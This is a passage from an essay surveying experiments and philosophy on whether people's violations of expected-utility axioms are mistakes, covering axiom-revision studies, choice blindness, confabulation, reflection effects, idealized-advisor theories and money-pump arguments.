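|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (same choice each time) | 52 | 13% | 0% | 79% | 8% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 19% | 2% | 78% | 2% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% | 12% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 41% | 0% | 55% | 5% |
| Independence | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Dominance | 194 | 49% | 21% | 29% | 1% |
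| All six axioms | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| All control rules | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% | 11% |

Dominance is the rule that if one lottery gives at least as good a chance as another of exceeding any given sum, you should choose it. Branch independence, the part of independence that the Allais choices break, is the rule that if two lotteries share a component, replacing it in both with another shouldn't change which lottery you prefer.

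When people resolved a conflict by changing only the rule or only their choices, they kept the axiom and changed their choices 79% of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations of the axioms are mistakes. But people also kept the control rules 36% of the time, although these rules make no sense. Some participants apparently change their choices to fit any rule they have accepted, so the appeal of the axioms doesn't account for all of the 79%.

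The case is also much weaker for independence than for transitivity or consistency. People changed their choices in only about a third of conflicts with independence, and left nearly half unresolved. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that the three axioms with the most unresolved conflicts all involve mixtures of lotteries, which are harder to understand. The results for dominance suggest that difficulty matters. It was the most popular rule, accepted by 90% of participants, and hardly anyone can, on reflection, prefer a lottery that is worse in every respect. Yet people left half of their conflicts with dominance unresolved. Tiredness may also have contributed, since in a version where it cost $1 to make one's own choice, people left 33% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 65% at their last.

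A follow-up with 500 people online tested only independence and its control, the opposite rule. Independence was accepted by 75% of participants and its opposite by 25%. When participants' choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, they changed the choices to fit 31% of the time for both rules. They gave up the rule 24% of the time for independence and 22% for its opposite. So although most participants accepted independence, their revisions provide no evidence that they saw their violations of it as mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute the similar revision rates to less attentive participants. But even in the laboratory, the pattern of revisions for independence did not differ significantly from that for its control, perhaps because there were only 29 control conflicts.

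Online participants who were more inclined to question their first answers, as measured by an extended cognitive reflection test, were less likely to revise their choices to fit the independence axiom. We would expect the opposite if people revised because they had grasped the axiom. Participants with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence 36% of the time and gave up the axiom 17% of the time. Those with above-average scores did the two about equally often, at 27% and 30%. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that the lower scorers may have had a stronger preference for following the axiom, or that people may use an axiom as a guide when they find a choice hard. One participant wrote that they had found the inconsistent choices the most troubling and had switched them all to what the rule would pick. This participant let the rule decide rather than discovering a preference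 they already had.

### Making it easier to reject an axiom

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that this design favoured the axioms, so they changed it. They dropped the control rules, called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules, and chose lotteries that give people a possible reason to violate them. The main part of their experiment, at the University of Bonn, had 237 participants and covered dominance, transitivity, branch independence and a version of consistency under which rearranging which numbers win which prizes shouldn't affect a choice if the chance of each prize stays the same.

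One of their problems was a choice between two lotteries, here called P and Q, that a random number from 1 to 100 decided:

| Lottery | 1–18 | 19–38 | 39–80 | 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Q | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but P gives a 42% chance of €9 and Q only 38%, so P dominates Q. Someone might still choose Q because they would hate to hold P and then see a number above 80.

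After making 20 choices, every participant reviewed all their decisions about each axiom together, even if they had not accepted the axiom or had not broken it. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person accepted the axiom in the end and changed their choices to obey it, and intentional if the person declined the axiom in the end and kept violating it. They did not classify other combinations, such as accepting an axiom while still breaking it.

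With 237 people and four axioms, there were 948 cases to classify. In 59% of them the person never broke the axiom, and in 16% the behaviour was unclear. About 70% of the violations in the remaining quarter were intentional, and the rest were mistakes. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for every axiom except dominance, where the two were about equally common.

Of all 948 cases, about 18% were intentional violations and 8% were mistakes. The results for individuals are less clear because more than half of the participants behaved too variably to classify. Only 11% never violated any axiom. Of the 81 people who violated at least one axiom and treated all their violations the same way, about two thirds persisted deliberately and the rest corrected themselves.

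"Intentional" may be too strong a word for some of these violations. About 71% of them came from people who declined the axiom both at the start and at the end. Their violations could be classified as intentional without their changing anything, whereas a violation was classified as a mistake only if the person revised at least one choice. Declining an axiom is also weak evidence of disagreeing with it. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that in their design, someone who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway gains little by handing the choice over. Others may decline because they like to choose for themselves.

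Herweg and colleagues raise the possibility that tired participants changed nothing. They reply that participants changed their minds about the axiom in 29% of the intentional violations, compared with 3% of the mistakes. This shows that some people reconsidered the axiom and rejected it, but not that people reconsidered it in the other 71% of intentional violations.

### The same decision in two forms

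Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, showed people two of their own choices and asked whether the situations differed enough to justify different answers, without naming the axioms or arguing for them. The study involved 596 Cornell University students, of whom 237 returned for a second session two to four weeks later. The students imagined investing for retirement, and the outcomes were sums they would have to live on each year from age 65. They received a fixed payment, so their answers had no financial consequences.

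All the questions came from a single decision tree. In one version, a person aged 35 chose between a safe investment that would pay $100,000 a year and a risky one. At 50, the risky investment would have done well or badly with equal probability, and the person would choose again. If it had done well, the choice was between $150,000 for certain and an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000. If it had done badly, the choice was between $72,000 for certain and an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000.

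The students saw choices from this tree in seven forms. Suppose someone starts with the risky investment and plans to gamble again whatever happens. A two-stage diagram of this plan shows a 50% chance of reaching each of the two later gambles. A one-stage diagram shows a 25% chance of $225,000, a 50% chance of $108,000 and a 25% chance of $52,000. These are two frames for the same lottery. In one comparison of this kind, 25% of the students chose the first option when it appeared in two stages, and 43% chose it when it appeared in one.

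Benjamin and colleagues divided the independence axiom into six simpler principles, each of which requires the same choice in two of the forms. They hoped students could judge such principles without a long explanation. When a student's choices conflicted, the computer showed both choices and let the student change one, both or neither. Students whose choices formed a cycle could rank the options or decline to. The whole procedure ran twice in each session.

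By the end of the second session, conflicts between forms had fallen from 22.4% of the possible cases to 8.4%, and cycles had fallen from 38.1% to 5.3%. The median number of inconsistencies per student had fallen from six to one, and the share of students with none had risen from 4% to 34%. Some inconsistencies returned between the sessions, but fewer than the students had started with, even though most students faced different sums of money the second time.

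About half of the prompts were placebos, in which students saw two choices that already agreed. They changed these only 1.9% of the time, whereas they made conflicting choices consistent 46% of the time. This difference shows that students didn't change their answers merely because someone asked about them. The placebos are weaker evidence that students weren't trying to please the experimenters, since a student who guessed that the experimenters wanted consistency would also have changed only the conflicting pairs.

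Students picked explanations for their decisions from a list. Of those who made their choices consistent, 46% said they had made a mistake the first time, and 38% said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for the axioms. The second answer could also mean that the students formed a preference during the experiment, in which case they had no earlier preference for the first choice to distort. Of those who kept different choices, 57% said that the situations really were different, and 25% said that some options were equally good.

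If students were only tidying up their answers, they might have ended one session consistently cautious and the next consistently bold. If they were getting closer to stable preferences, their final choices in the two sessions should have agreed more than their first ones did. Agreement between the sessions rose from 68.1% of first choices to 72.2% of final choices, and from 72.5% to 77.7% among students who faced the same sums both times. So the students did move towards having the same preferences in both sessions, but by much less than their inconsistencies fell, which means that much of the new consistency held only within a session.

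Students did not improve on one principle, which requires people to choose the same way at age 50 whether they consider the later choices alone or as part of a whole plan that includes the safe investment. They violated it in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end. A person might become bolder after turning down a guaranteed $100,000, because the later sums would then look like losses beside it. Benjamin and colleagues tested a model of this kind and found that about as many students became more cautious as became bolder. The students may have had different reasons for their violations, or the principle may have been hard to see in the diagrams, but we can't tell which from the persistence alone.

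Before making any choices, more than half the students said they could imagine preferring a first prize to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. Yet when shown such cycles in their own choices, they ranked the options 73% of the time. Of those who refused, 46% said they didn't know what they preferred, and only 15% said the options were equally good. These people may have had trouble with completeness, the axiom that a person can compare any two lotteries, rather than with transitivity.

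### Arguments on both sides

Experimenters at the University of Osnabrück in Germany repeated Slovic and Tversky's 1974 test with 147 people, who received real payments. Participants answered two Allais-type questions among 28 others. They then saw both answers again with an argument for the opposite behaviour, which the instructions attributed to "some economists", and chose again. As in the original test, violators saw Savage's argument and everyone else saw Allais's.

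The share of participants who violated the sure-thing principle was 41% both before and after the arguments. Violations were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and its reverse beforehand, but afterwards 50 people showed Allais's pattern and only 11 the reverse. The experimenters concluded that violating the principle can be reasonable, and that explaining it to people doesn't increase compliance overall.

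The share of violators stayed at 41% even though many participants switched. Of the 60 people who had violated the principle, 32 (53%) switched to obeying it, and of the 87 who had obeyed it, 33 (38%) switched to violating it. The two groups of switchers were almost the same size because more people had started out obeying. If 60% of the participants had violated the principle at first and had switched at the same rates, the share of violators would have fallen to about 43%. These participants readily switched to whichever choice the argument favored, whereas Slovic and Tversky's participants rarely switched after reading the arguments.

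The experimenters also judged Allais's argument more persuasive, because 31 people adopted his pattern after reading it and only 16 gave it up after reading Savage's. But more people read Allais's argument. The two were about equally effective, since Allais's persuaded 36% of its readers to adopt his pattern and Savage's persuaded at least 38% of those who had started with that pattern to give it up. Most people who had shown the reverse pattern, for which nobody seems to have a good argument, abandoned it.

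The experiment had no control group that answered the questions twice without reading an argument. Since people often answer the same risky question differently the second time, some of the 65 switches must have been random. The final imbalance of 50 to 11 is too large to be noise, but the arguments may have produced it, since participants read a case for Allais's pattern and none for its reverse. The experiment does show that Savage's argument fails to persuade many people who have just read it, though they may have either understood and rejected it or not followed it.

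### A second look without an argument

Some researchers let people choose again without showing them axioms or arguments. Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman (2024) had people divide budgets between risky payoffs, then showed them their earlier decisions and let them revise. Others have posed the same problems over several rounds. Herweg and colleagues report that people in these studies generally become more consistent with expected utility theory when they reconsider.

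With no axiom on the screen, participants are much less able to guess what the experimenter wants to see. But as Nielsen and Rehbeck object, the second choice isn't clearly better informed than the first. The person has learned nothing new about what the choices imply, and the researcher observes only that the two choices differ. A move towards consistency is still informative, because careless second answers would be unlikely to produce it.

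When a task has a correct answer, researchers can check whether the second choice is better. In *Fast, Then Slow*, Gaudeul and Crosetto (2023) gave people a fixed budget to buy petrol and let them keep what they didn't spend, so the best offer was always the one with the lowest price per litre. The screen showed sizes and prices but not the price per litre. The attraction effect is the tendency to favour an option because a clearly worse version of it is also available. For example, 2 litres for €3.00 looks good next to 2 litres for €3.40, although 3 litres for €4.20 is cheaper per litre than either. The effect violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, as in the example of the $10 and $7 lotteries.

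Participants had 20 seconds to look at each set of offers and could change their selection as often as they liked. The computer then picked one of the 20 seconds at random and paid them for whatever they had selected at that moment. This gave them a reason to choose something quickly and then improve on it.

In the first experiment, with 111 people, the favoured offer was up to about 25 percentage points ahead of its competitor in the first few seconds, but its lead had almost vanished by the end. Some of the decline came from slower, more careful people making their first selection later, but most of it came from people changing their minds. In a second experiment, with 198 people, nearly all non-students, the effect fell to about a third of its peak. It remained strong only when the two main offers had the same price per litre, so people lost no money by choosing the favoured offer.

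Revising corrected errors here because everyone wanted the cheapest petrol and the researchers knew which offer that was. The Allais problem has no answer that researchers can identify as correct in this way, and people who use extra time to improve a price calculation won't necessarily use it to bring their attitudes to risk into line with an axiom. The result for equal offers is still relevant to preferences. If two options are equally good to a person, revision may never remove the influence of the frame or the other options, and an observer who infers a strict preference from such a choice will be wrong however long the person had to think.

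### Why the experiments disagree

Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants mostly sided with the axioms, unlike Herweg and colleagues' participants. One reason is that Nielsen and Rehbeck let people reconsider only if they had first accepted an axiom and then broken it. This excludes the clearest deliberate violators, people who declined the axiom, broke it and would have kept breaking it.

Herweg and colleagues measured how much this matters by recalculating their results with only the people who had accepted the axiom at the start. They also recruited another 112 people to test the effect of the display. Their main displays showed which prize each lottery would pay for each number, as in the table for P and Q, so people could easily see what they might miss. The extra group saw only a list of each lottery's prizes and probabilities, as Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had. The table gives the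 share of clearly classified violations that were intentional.

| Axiom | Main experiment | Only people who first accepted the axiom | Plain display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 45% | 13% | no violations |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% | 83% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% | 71% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% | 87% |

Excluding people who had declined an axiom lowers the intentional share by about 30 percentage points for each axiom. The plain display hardly changes that share, except that nobody violated dominance once the better lottery was easy to spot. So the display affects how many violations people commit, but apparently not whether they stand by them.

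Selection can't account for the whole disagreement. Nielsen and Rehbeck let people revise only if they had accepted the axiom they broke, but more than 85% of violators had. Including the rest would have raised the number of conflicts from 468 to about 550. Even if all of the extra 80 or so had been intentional violations, corrected violations would still have outnumbered intentional ones by about 220 to 140.

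The larger difference is that people in Bonn accepted the axioms less often to begin with, 61% of the time on average compared with about 85% in Ohio. For branch independence, the axiom at issue in the Allais problem, the figures were 40% and 82%. Benjamin and colleagues had suggested a possible cause. People may find a sensible rule more attractive when they see it among several absurd ones, and nothing on the screen reminds them why they might want to break it. If so, the absurd rules, which served as controls for people's willingness to accept any rule, also raised acceptance of the real ones. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Herweg and colleagues also changed the wording, the diagrams and the examples when they removed the control rules. The students in Bonn may also have understood branch independence better, and liked it less for that reason.

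Arguments can also push people towards a rule or away from it. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants how their choices had departed from a rule, but gave them no reason for departing from it. In Osnabrück, everyone who had obeyed the sure-thing principle read a reason to break it, and more than a third then broke it. Each experiment therefore measures how people respond to the considerations the experimenter mentions, not how they would choose after hearing every relevant one. A related experiment at Osnabrück came closer by showing some people both arguments. They switched about as often as people who saw only one, which suggests that they weren't merely following the last advice they had read.

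Pressure to please the experimenter is harder to rule out. Researchers have tried neutral wording, payment, control rules, placebo prompts and questions about motives. In Benjamin and colleagues' experiment, only 1% of those who revised and 3% of those who didn't said they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted, but people who want to please an experimenter may not admit it. The control rules provide the best estimate of this pressure, because Nielsen and Rehbeck presented them in the same way as the axioms. By that estimate, the pressure is too weak to explain why people corrected their intransitive choices, but it could explain most of their corrections to choices that violated independence.

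The experiments also differ in what happened when a participant did nothing. In Ohio and Bonn, the earlier choices stood unless the participant changed them. Nielsen and Rehbeck treated an unchanged conflict as unresolved, while Herweg and colleagues counted it as intentional if the participant had declined the axiom. In Osnabrück everyone had to answer again, which removes any bias toward leaving choices unchanged but allows more random change.

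People can keep a choice for reasons unrelated to the one the experimenter has in mind. Benjamin and colleagues mention a study of Americans with Medicare drug insurance, in which interviewers helped people find the cheapest plan on the official website. Few wanted to switch. Some said a relative had chosen their plan, and others said they were satisfied enough and feared a new plan might be worse in some way they couldn't foresee. An observer who took their refusal as a considered preference for the old plan's features would have been wrong.

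## How reflection itself goes wrong

To reconsider a choice, a person has to remember what they chose and work out why. Psychologists have found that people can get both wrong, and that thinking about a choice sometimes creates a new preference instead of uncovering an old one.

### Defending a choice you didn't make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women each and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Three times per person, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

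People objected at once to only 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13%. Counting those who said later that they had noticed something raises the figure to at most 26%. People missed swaps between very different faces about as often as swaps between similar ones. Johansson and colleagues named this effect choice blindness.

Most people explained a choice they hadn't made. Some mentioned features that only the face in their hand had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Psychologists call this confabulation, giving a false explanation without meaning to deceive. A few people described the original face instead, praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices.

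In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) tried a similar swap with text. Fifty people compared pairs of answers from an AI system, as annotators do when companies train language models on human preferences, and they failed to report 91% of 200 swaps. One participant picked an answer about the planet Venus and its link with the devil. The screen then showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. The result suggests that many of these preferences were weak or quickly forgotten, though a missed swap doesn't make the original comparison wrong, and real annotators don't normally face swaps. The participants also agreed with the existing labels for such pairs only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

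People may also notice a swap and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran the task on a computer and measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs and reported 56% of the swaps at the time. When they later saw all the pairs on a sheet, they picked out 83% of the swaps they hadn't reported, with few false alarms. Their pupils had also widened at the unreported swaps. Some had assumed they pressed the wrong key, and nine of the ten people who never reported a swap thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

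This is strong evidence against assuming that people who said nothing noticed nothing, at least for colour photographs on a screen. When Grassi and colleagues used black-and-white faces, which are closer to the original material, people later identified only 29% of the unreported swaps. They may have forgotten the faces or never noticed the swaps. In the card trick, participants also couldn't blame a mismatch on pressing the wrong key. The original 13% therefore probably understates how many people noticed, but nobody knows by how much. The explanations were unreliable whether or not people noticed, since eight of the ten silent participants admitted giving reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen.

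### From false feedback to a new preference

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), 40 people chose between the same pairs of faces twice. In the first round, the experimenter sometimes swapped the photographs and handed them the face they had rejected. People chose the same face again 93% of the time when there had been no swap, and 57% of the time when there had. When they hadn't noticed the swap, they chose the same face only 44% of the time, so they mostly switched to the one they had originally rejected. But people with weak preferences are probably more likely both to miss a swap and to change their minds anyway, so the 57% figure, which covers all swaps, is the fairer one to compare with 93%.

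Psychologists had long claimed that choosing something makes people like it more. Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the usual experiments couldn't establish this. Suppose someone rates two paintings equally, chooses one, and then rates the chosen one higher. The choice may have changed their taste, or it may have revealed a preference that the first ratings measured badly. Chen and Risen found the same spread in ratings when people gave both sets of ratings before choosing. The card trick avoids this problem because the experimenter reverses choices at random, whatever the person prefers.

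The trick may still work through memory, if people want to repeat what they believe they chose before. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, a 2017 study, people who had accepted false feedback about their answers later misremembered 68% of those answers in the direction of the feedback, compared with 19% of the answers that the experimenters had left alone. But in the face experiment, the swaps also affected how people rated single faces at the end. On a ten-point scale, people rated the face they had first chosen 1.2 points above the rejected one when there had been no swap, and only 0.2 points above it after a swap.

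Giving reasons seems to strengthen the effect. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) secretly altered people's answers to questions about political issues. Some participants only had to confirm the altered answers, while others also had to argue for them. A week later, both groups had moved towards the false answers, but those who had argued for them had moved considerably further. These participants set out the grounds for a view, as reflection is supposed to involve, but the experimenter had chosen the view for them.

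The evidence about votes is weaker. During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered survey answers to place people in the opposite political camp. People detected no more than 22% of the changes, and some of them shifted their voting intentions. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no such shift in Argentina. Their participants were also less confident about altered answers than about unaltered ones, even when they didn't detect the change.

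### Do people know why they choose?

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had already questioned people's explanations in their 1977 paper *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little direct access to the processes behind their choices. They argued that people explain a choice with a plausible theory about why anyone would make it, so an outsider could explain it just as well.

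Critics doubt that the stockings show this. In 2014 Ben Newell and David Shanks pointed out that the shoppers probably examined the stockings from left to right and, finding none better than the last, took the last. Position would then have affected the order of comparison without being anyone's reason for choosing. A shopper who said that the last pair felt softest may have accurately reported a mistaken impression. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) calls the original paper's legacy mixed, because researchers cite it constantly but nobody had built an experimental programme on it. It proposes choice blindness as a way to build one. A card trick can prove that a particular person's explanation is false, whereas the stockings experiment only revealed a discrepancy across a group.

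When options are described by labelled attributes, people know more about their reasons than Nisbett and Wilson thought. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then stated how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments with homes, and 0.57 with films. About half of the participants choosing homes used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when these participants were excluded.

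Morris and colleagues also paid other people to infer a participant's weights from all of that participant's choices. The observers' average correlations were 0.17 lower than the participants' own for homes and 0.25 lower for films, even though only the observers had a financial reason to be accurate. This contradicts the claim that an outsider could do just as well. But the researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and had given them the list of attributes. Someone looking at a face or a pair of stockings has no such help. The 2021 paper *People confabulate with high confidence* suggests that people confabulate more when they have weak internal evidence for a decision. An observer can therefore reasonably ask someone how they trade off rent against floor space, but should put less trust in their explanation of why they like a face.

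### Listing reasons before choosing

If people struggle to say why they like something, asking them for reasons might change what they choose. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) tested this in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, in which 43 female students rated five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half of the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their degree and career plans. The experimenter then let each student choose a poster to take home without being watched.

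In the control group, 20 of 21 students took a painting, compared with 14 of 22 among those who had listed reasons. About three and a half weeks later, another experimenter phoned to ask whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up or meant to keep it, how much they liked it and what they would sell it for. On average, the students who had listed reasons scored about half a standard deviation lower on these measures.

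Wilson and colleagues think that the students wrote down whatever was easiest to put into words. The students gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, although almost nobody in the control group wanted one. Their ratings then closely followed the reasons they had written. As the reasons faded over the next few weeks, their usual taste returned, and the poster they had chosen didn't suit it. If this is right, the choice made without analysis was the better guide to what these students wanted.

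That explanation doesn't fit all the data. Students who listed reasons but still took a painting were also less satisfied than control students with paintings, even though analysis hadn't led them to choose a different kind of poster. The groups are too small to settle the matter, and Wilson and colleagues say their explanation needs a more direct test. They also expect the effect only when the reasons that come to mind conflict with the person's initial feeling. It should be less likely when people know the subject well, or when the object is easy to explain, like a can opener.

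In 1991, Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had found that people who analysed their reasons agreed less with experts about strawberry jams, and with other students about university courses. Disagreeing with experts about jam isn't harmful, so the poster study measured the students' own satisfaction. The evidence for this effect still comes mainly from small experiments by Wilson's group. A related finding by Schooler has replicated better. In 2014, dozens of laboratories confirmed that describing a face in words makes people worse at recognising it. Accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points when people wrote the description just before the test, and by about 4 when they wrote it 20 minutes earlier. So putting an impression into words can distort it, but the face experiments don't show that people will regret their choices.

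In 2006 Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues made a much stronger claim, that people choose better between complicated options after a few minutes of distraction than after a few minutes of deliberation. They thought that unconscious thought could weigh many attributes better than conscious thought. In 2015 Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested this on 399 people, under conditions that earlier work suggested would favour the effect, and found no advantage for distraction. In their review of earlier studies, the positive results came from small samples. Analysing reasons may worsen people's judgement of a picture, but that doesn't justify deciding without thinking. Deliberation clearly helped the petrol buyers who had to compare prices.

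### What a fully informed self would want

An observer could try to avoid these problems by asking what a person would want if they reflected perfectly. The philosopher Peter Railton developed such an account in two 1986 papers, *Moral Realism* and *Facts and Values*. He imagines a traveller, Lonnie, who feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated, and that milk will make him feel worse while clear fluids would help. If he reasoned without error and had full and vivid knowledge of his body and circumstances, this idealized Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Railton holds that this is what is good for Lonnie.

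The adviser's wishes for Lonnie matter here, rather than his wishes for himself. A fully informed person has no use for a map, so if we asked only what he would want for himself, we would wrongly conclude that someone lost in a strange town has no reason to want one.

David Sobel objected in 1994 that there may be no single informed viewpoint. To advise someone on how to live, the adviser must know what each possible life would be like. Description can't convey some experiences, so suppose the adviser lives each life in turn. An adviser who has already lived other lives can't experience the life of an Amish farmer the way a farmer who has never known any alternative does. Wiping the adviser's memory between lives would solve this, but they would need all the memories back at the end to compare the lives. Sobel saw no reason to assume that someone who suddenly remembered so many incompatible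 outlooks would judge them well.

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that the adviser's personality raises a further problem. A timid person and a bold one can learn the same facts about life at sea and react to them differently. An adviser who could fully appreciate every life would need incompatible traits, or would have to change so much that the actual person might not recognise the adviser as a version of themselves. It would then be unclear why the person should accept the advice.

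These objections are strongest against theories that require full information about whole lives. Lonnie needs only one fact, and he would change his drink as soon as he learned it. An observer can correct a specific false belief and watch whether the choice changes, without needing a perfect adviser. But this method can't settle whether a person should become a monk or a sailor. Yudkowsky proposes that AI should act on what people would want if they knew more. His proposal faces the same objections whenever it goes beyond correcting particular errors.

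### The same reasons in a different order

Sobel's worry about the sequence of lives also applies to ordinary decisions. Suppose someone is deciding whether to move to a city for a job. Better pay is a reason of strength 5 to move, and leaving friends behind is a reason of strength 4 to stay. The person gives a reason full weight if they have no leaning yet or already lean its way, but only half weight if it opposes their current leaning.

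If they think about the pay first, they lean towards moving, and their friends then count for half:

5 − 0.5 × 4 = 3.

They decide to move. If they think about their friends first, they lean towards staying, and the pay counts for half:

−4 + 0.5 × 5 = −1.5.

They decide to stay. Both decisions are stable. A person who already leans towards moving will get 3 every time they review the two reasons, in either order, and a person who leans towards staying will always get −1.5. Their later choices may satisfy every axiom, so checking them for consistency would reveal nothing wrong. Yet moving is worth 3 units more than staying in one person's utility function and 1.5 units less in the other's.

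If the person would stop discounting opposing reasons once they noticed the habit, the discount is a mistake. Counting both reasons in full gives 5 − 4 = 1, so they should move, and they have a single reflective preference. But they may still endorse the discount after noticing it. Someone who has vividly imagined evenings with their friends may conclude that more money would buy little they care about, while someone who has imagined the career may conclude that good friendships survive distance. Both know the same facts, so more information won't make them agree.

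The order doesn't always matter. Let a be the strength of the reason for moving, b the strength of the reason for staying, and d the fraction at which opposing reasons count. The two orders lead to different stable decisions only if

d < a/b < 1/d.

With d = 0.5, each reason must be less than twice as strong as the other. If the pay had a strength of 9, even a person who first considered their friends would reach −4 + 0.5 × 9 = 0.5 and lean towards moving. On review, they would settle at 9 − 0.5 × 4 = 7.

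The order in which people consider reasons affects real valuations too. Eric Johnson and colleagues reported in 2007 that people selling a mug think first of reasons to keep it, while people buying one think first of reasons to keep their money, which helps explain why sellers demand more than buyers offer. When the experimenters had people consider the reasons in the opposite order, the gap largely disappeared. This doesn't show that either valuation would survive long reflection, as both valuations in the example do.

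If people reflect as in the example, an observer can still learn which options a person would prefer regardless of the order of reflection. For options that are closer together, the person has several reflective utility functions, each stable once reached. To choose one or average them, the observer needs a rule that doesn't come from the person's own reasons.

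## Whether a violation kept on reflection is a mistake

Expected utility theory could supply such a rule if its axioms bind even people who have thought about them and still disagree. A violation that someone fully understands and keeps isn't a mistake in the sense used so far, but it might still be irrational. *Risk and Rationality*, a review of a book by Buchak in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, distinguishes three responses to the Allais choices: give up expected utility theory, call the choices irrational however reasonable they look, or redescribe the outcomes until the choices fit. The usual argument that the choices are irrational is that they would lead a person to pay for something they could have had for free.

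### The professor and the dean

Gustafsson (2022) gives the fullest recent defence of this argument in *Money-Pump Arguments*. In his opening example, set in 1955, a professor chooses between a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor thinks each step up in rank is worth losing $500, so they prefer full to associate and associate to assistant. But they don't think two steps are worth losing $1,000, so they also prefer assistant to full.

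The professor starts with the full professorship. The professor pays the dean $20 to replace it with the assistant job, another $20 to replace that with the associate job, and a third $20 to get the full professorship back. The professor ends up with the same job and $60 less.

A professor who knows about all three offers can avoid this. They can see that once they held the associate job, they would pay to get the full professorship back, so accepting the associate job would leave them with their original job and $60 less than they started with. They prefer to stay an assistant professor, so they stop after one swap, having paid $20 for a job they prefer to their original one.

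Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The professor again holds the full professorship, and the dean announces the whole sequence in advance:

1. The professor may pay $20 to keep the full professorship and hear no more offers.
2. If they refuse, they may swap it for the associate job, free of charge, and hear no more offers.
3. If they refuse again, they may swap it for the assistant job, also free.

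The professor reasons backwards from the last offer. They would accept the assistant job if they reached that offer, so the offer of the associate job is in effect a choice between associate and assistant, and they would take associate. The opening offer is then a choice between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate job. If the higher rank is worth more than $20 to them, they pay, even though they could have kept both the full professorship and the $20 by refusing every offer.

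Earlier money pumps of this kind worked only if the victim expected to choose rationally even after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this weakness by using sequences that end as soon as the victim makes the choice that backward reasoning recommends. The professor pays at once and never reaches the later offers.

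### A coin toss for the Allais chooser

The argument for independence is similar. In a dollar version of the Allais problem, A is a sure $1 million, and B gives an 89% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. C is an 11% chance of $1 million, and D is a 10% chance of $5 million.

Someone who prefers A to B and D to C should be willing to pay a little, say $20, to swap B for A or C for D. Suppose they hold a ticket that gives them C if a coin lands heads and B if it lands tails. After the toss, a trader will offer to replace C with D, or B with A, for $20. They will accept in both cases.

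Before the toss, the original ticket gives a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. A ticket for D on heads and A on tails gives the same chances. So they can foresee that they will spend $20 without improving their prospects. If the trader offers to go away for $10, they will pay, although they could have kept the original ticket for free by refusing to swap.

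Gustafsson adapts this argument from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. Instead of independence, it assumes only the much weaker principle that losing $10 is better than losing $20 when the chances are otherwise the same. Buchak, who defends the Allais choices, accepts this principle. Gustafsson also constructs money pumps for completeness and transitivity. For continuity he has only something close to a money pump, in which the victim pays a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small chance of getting anything in return.

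### Sticking to a plan

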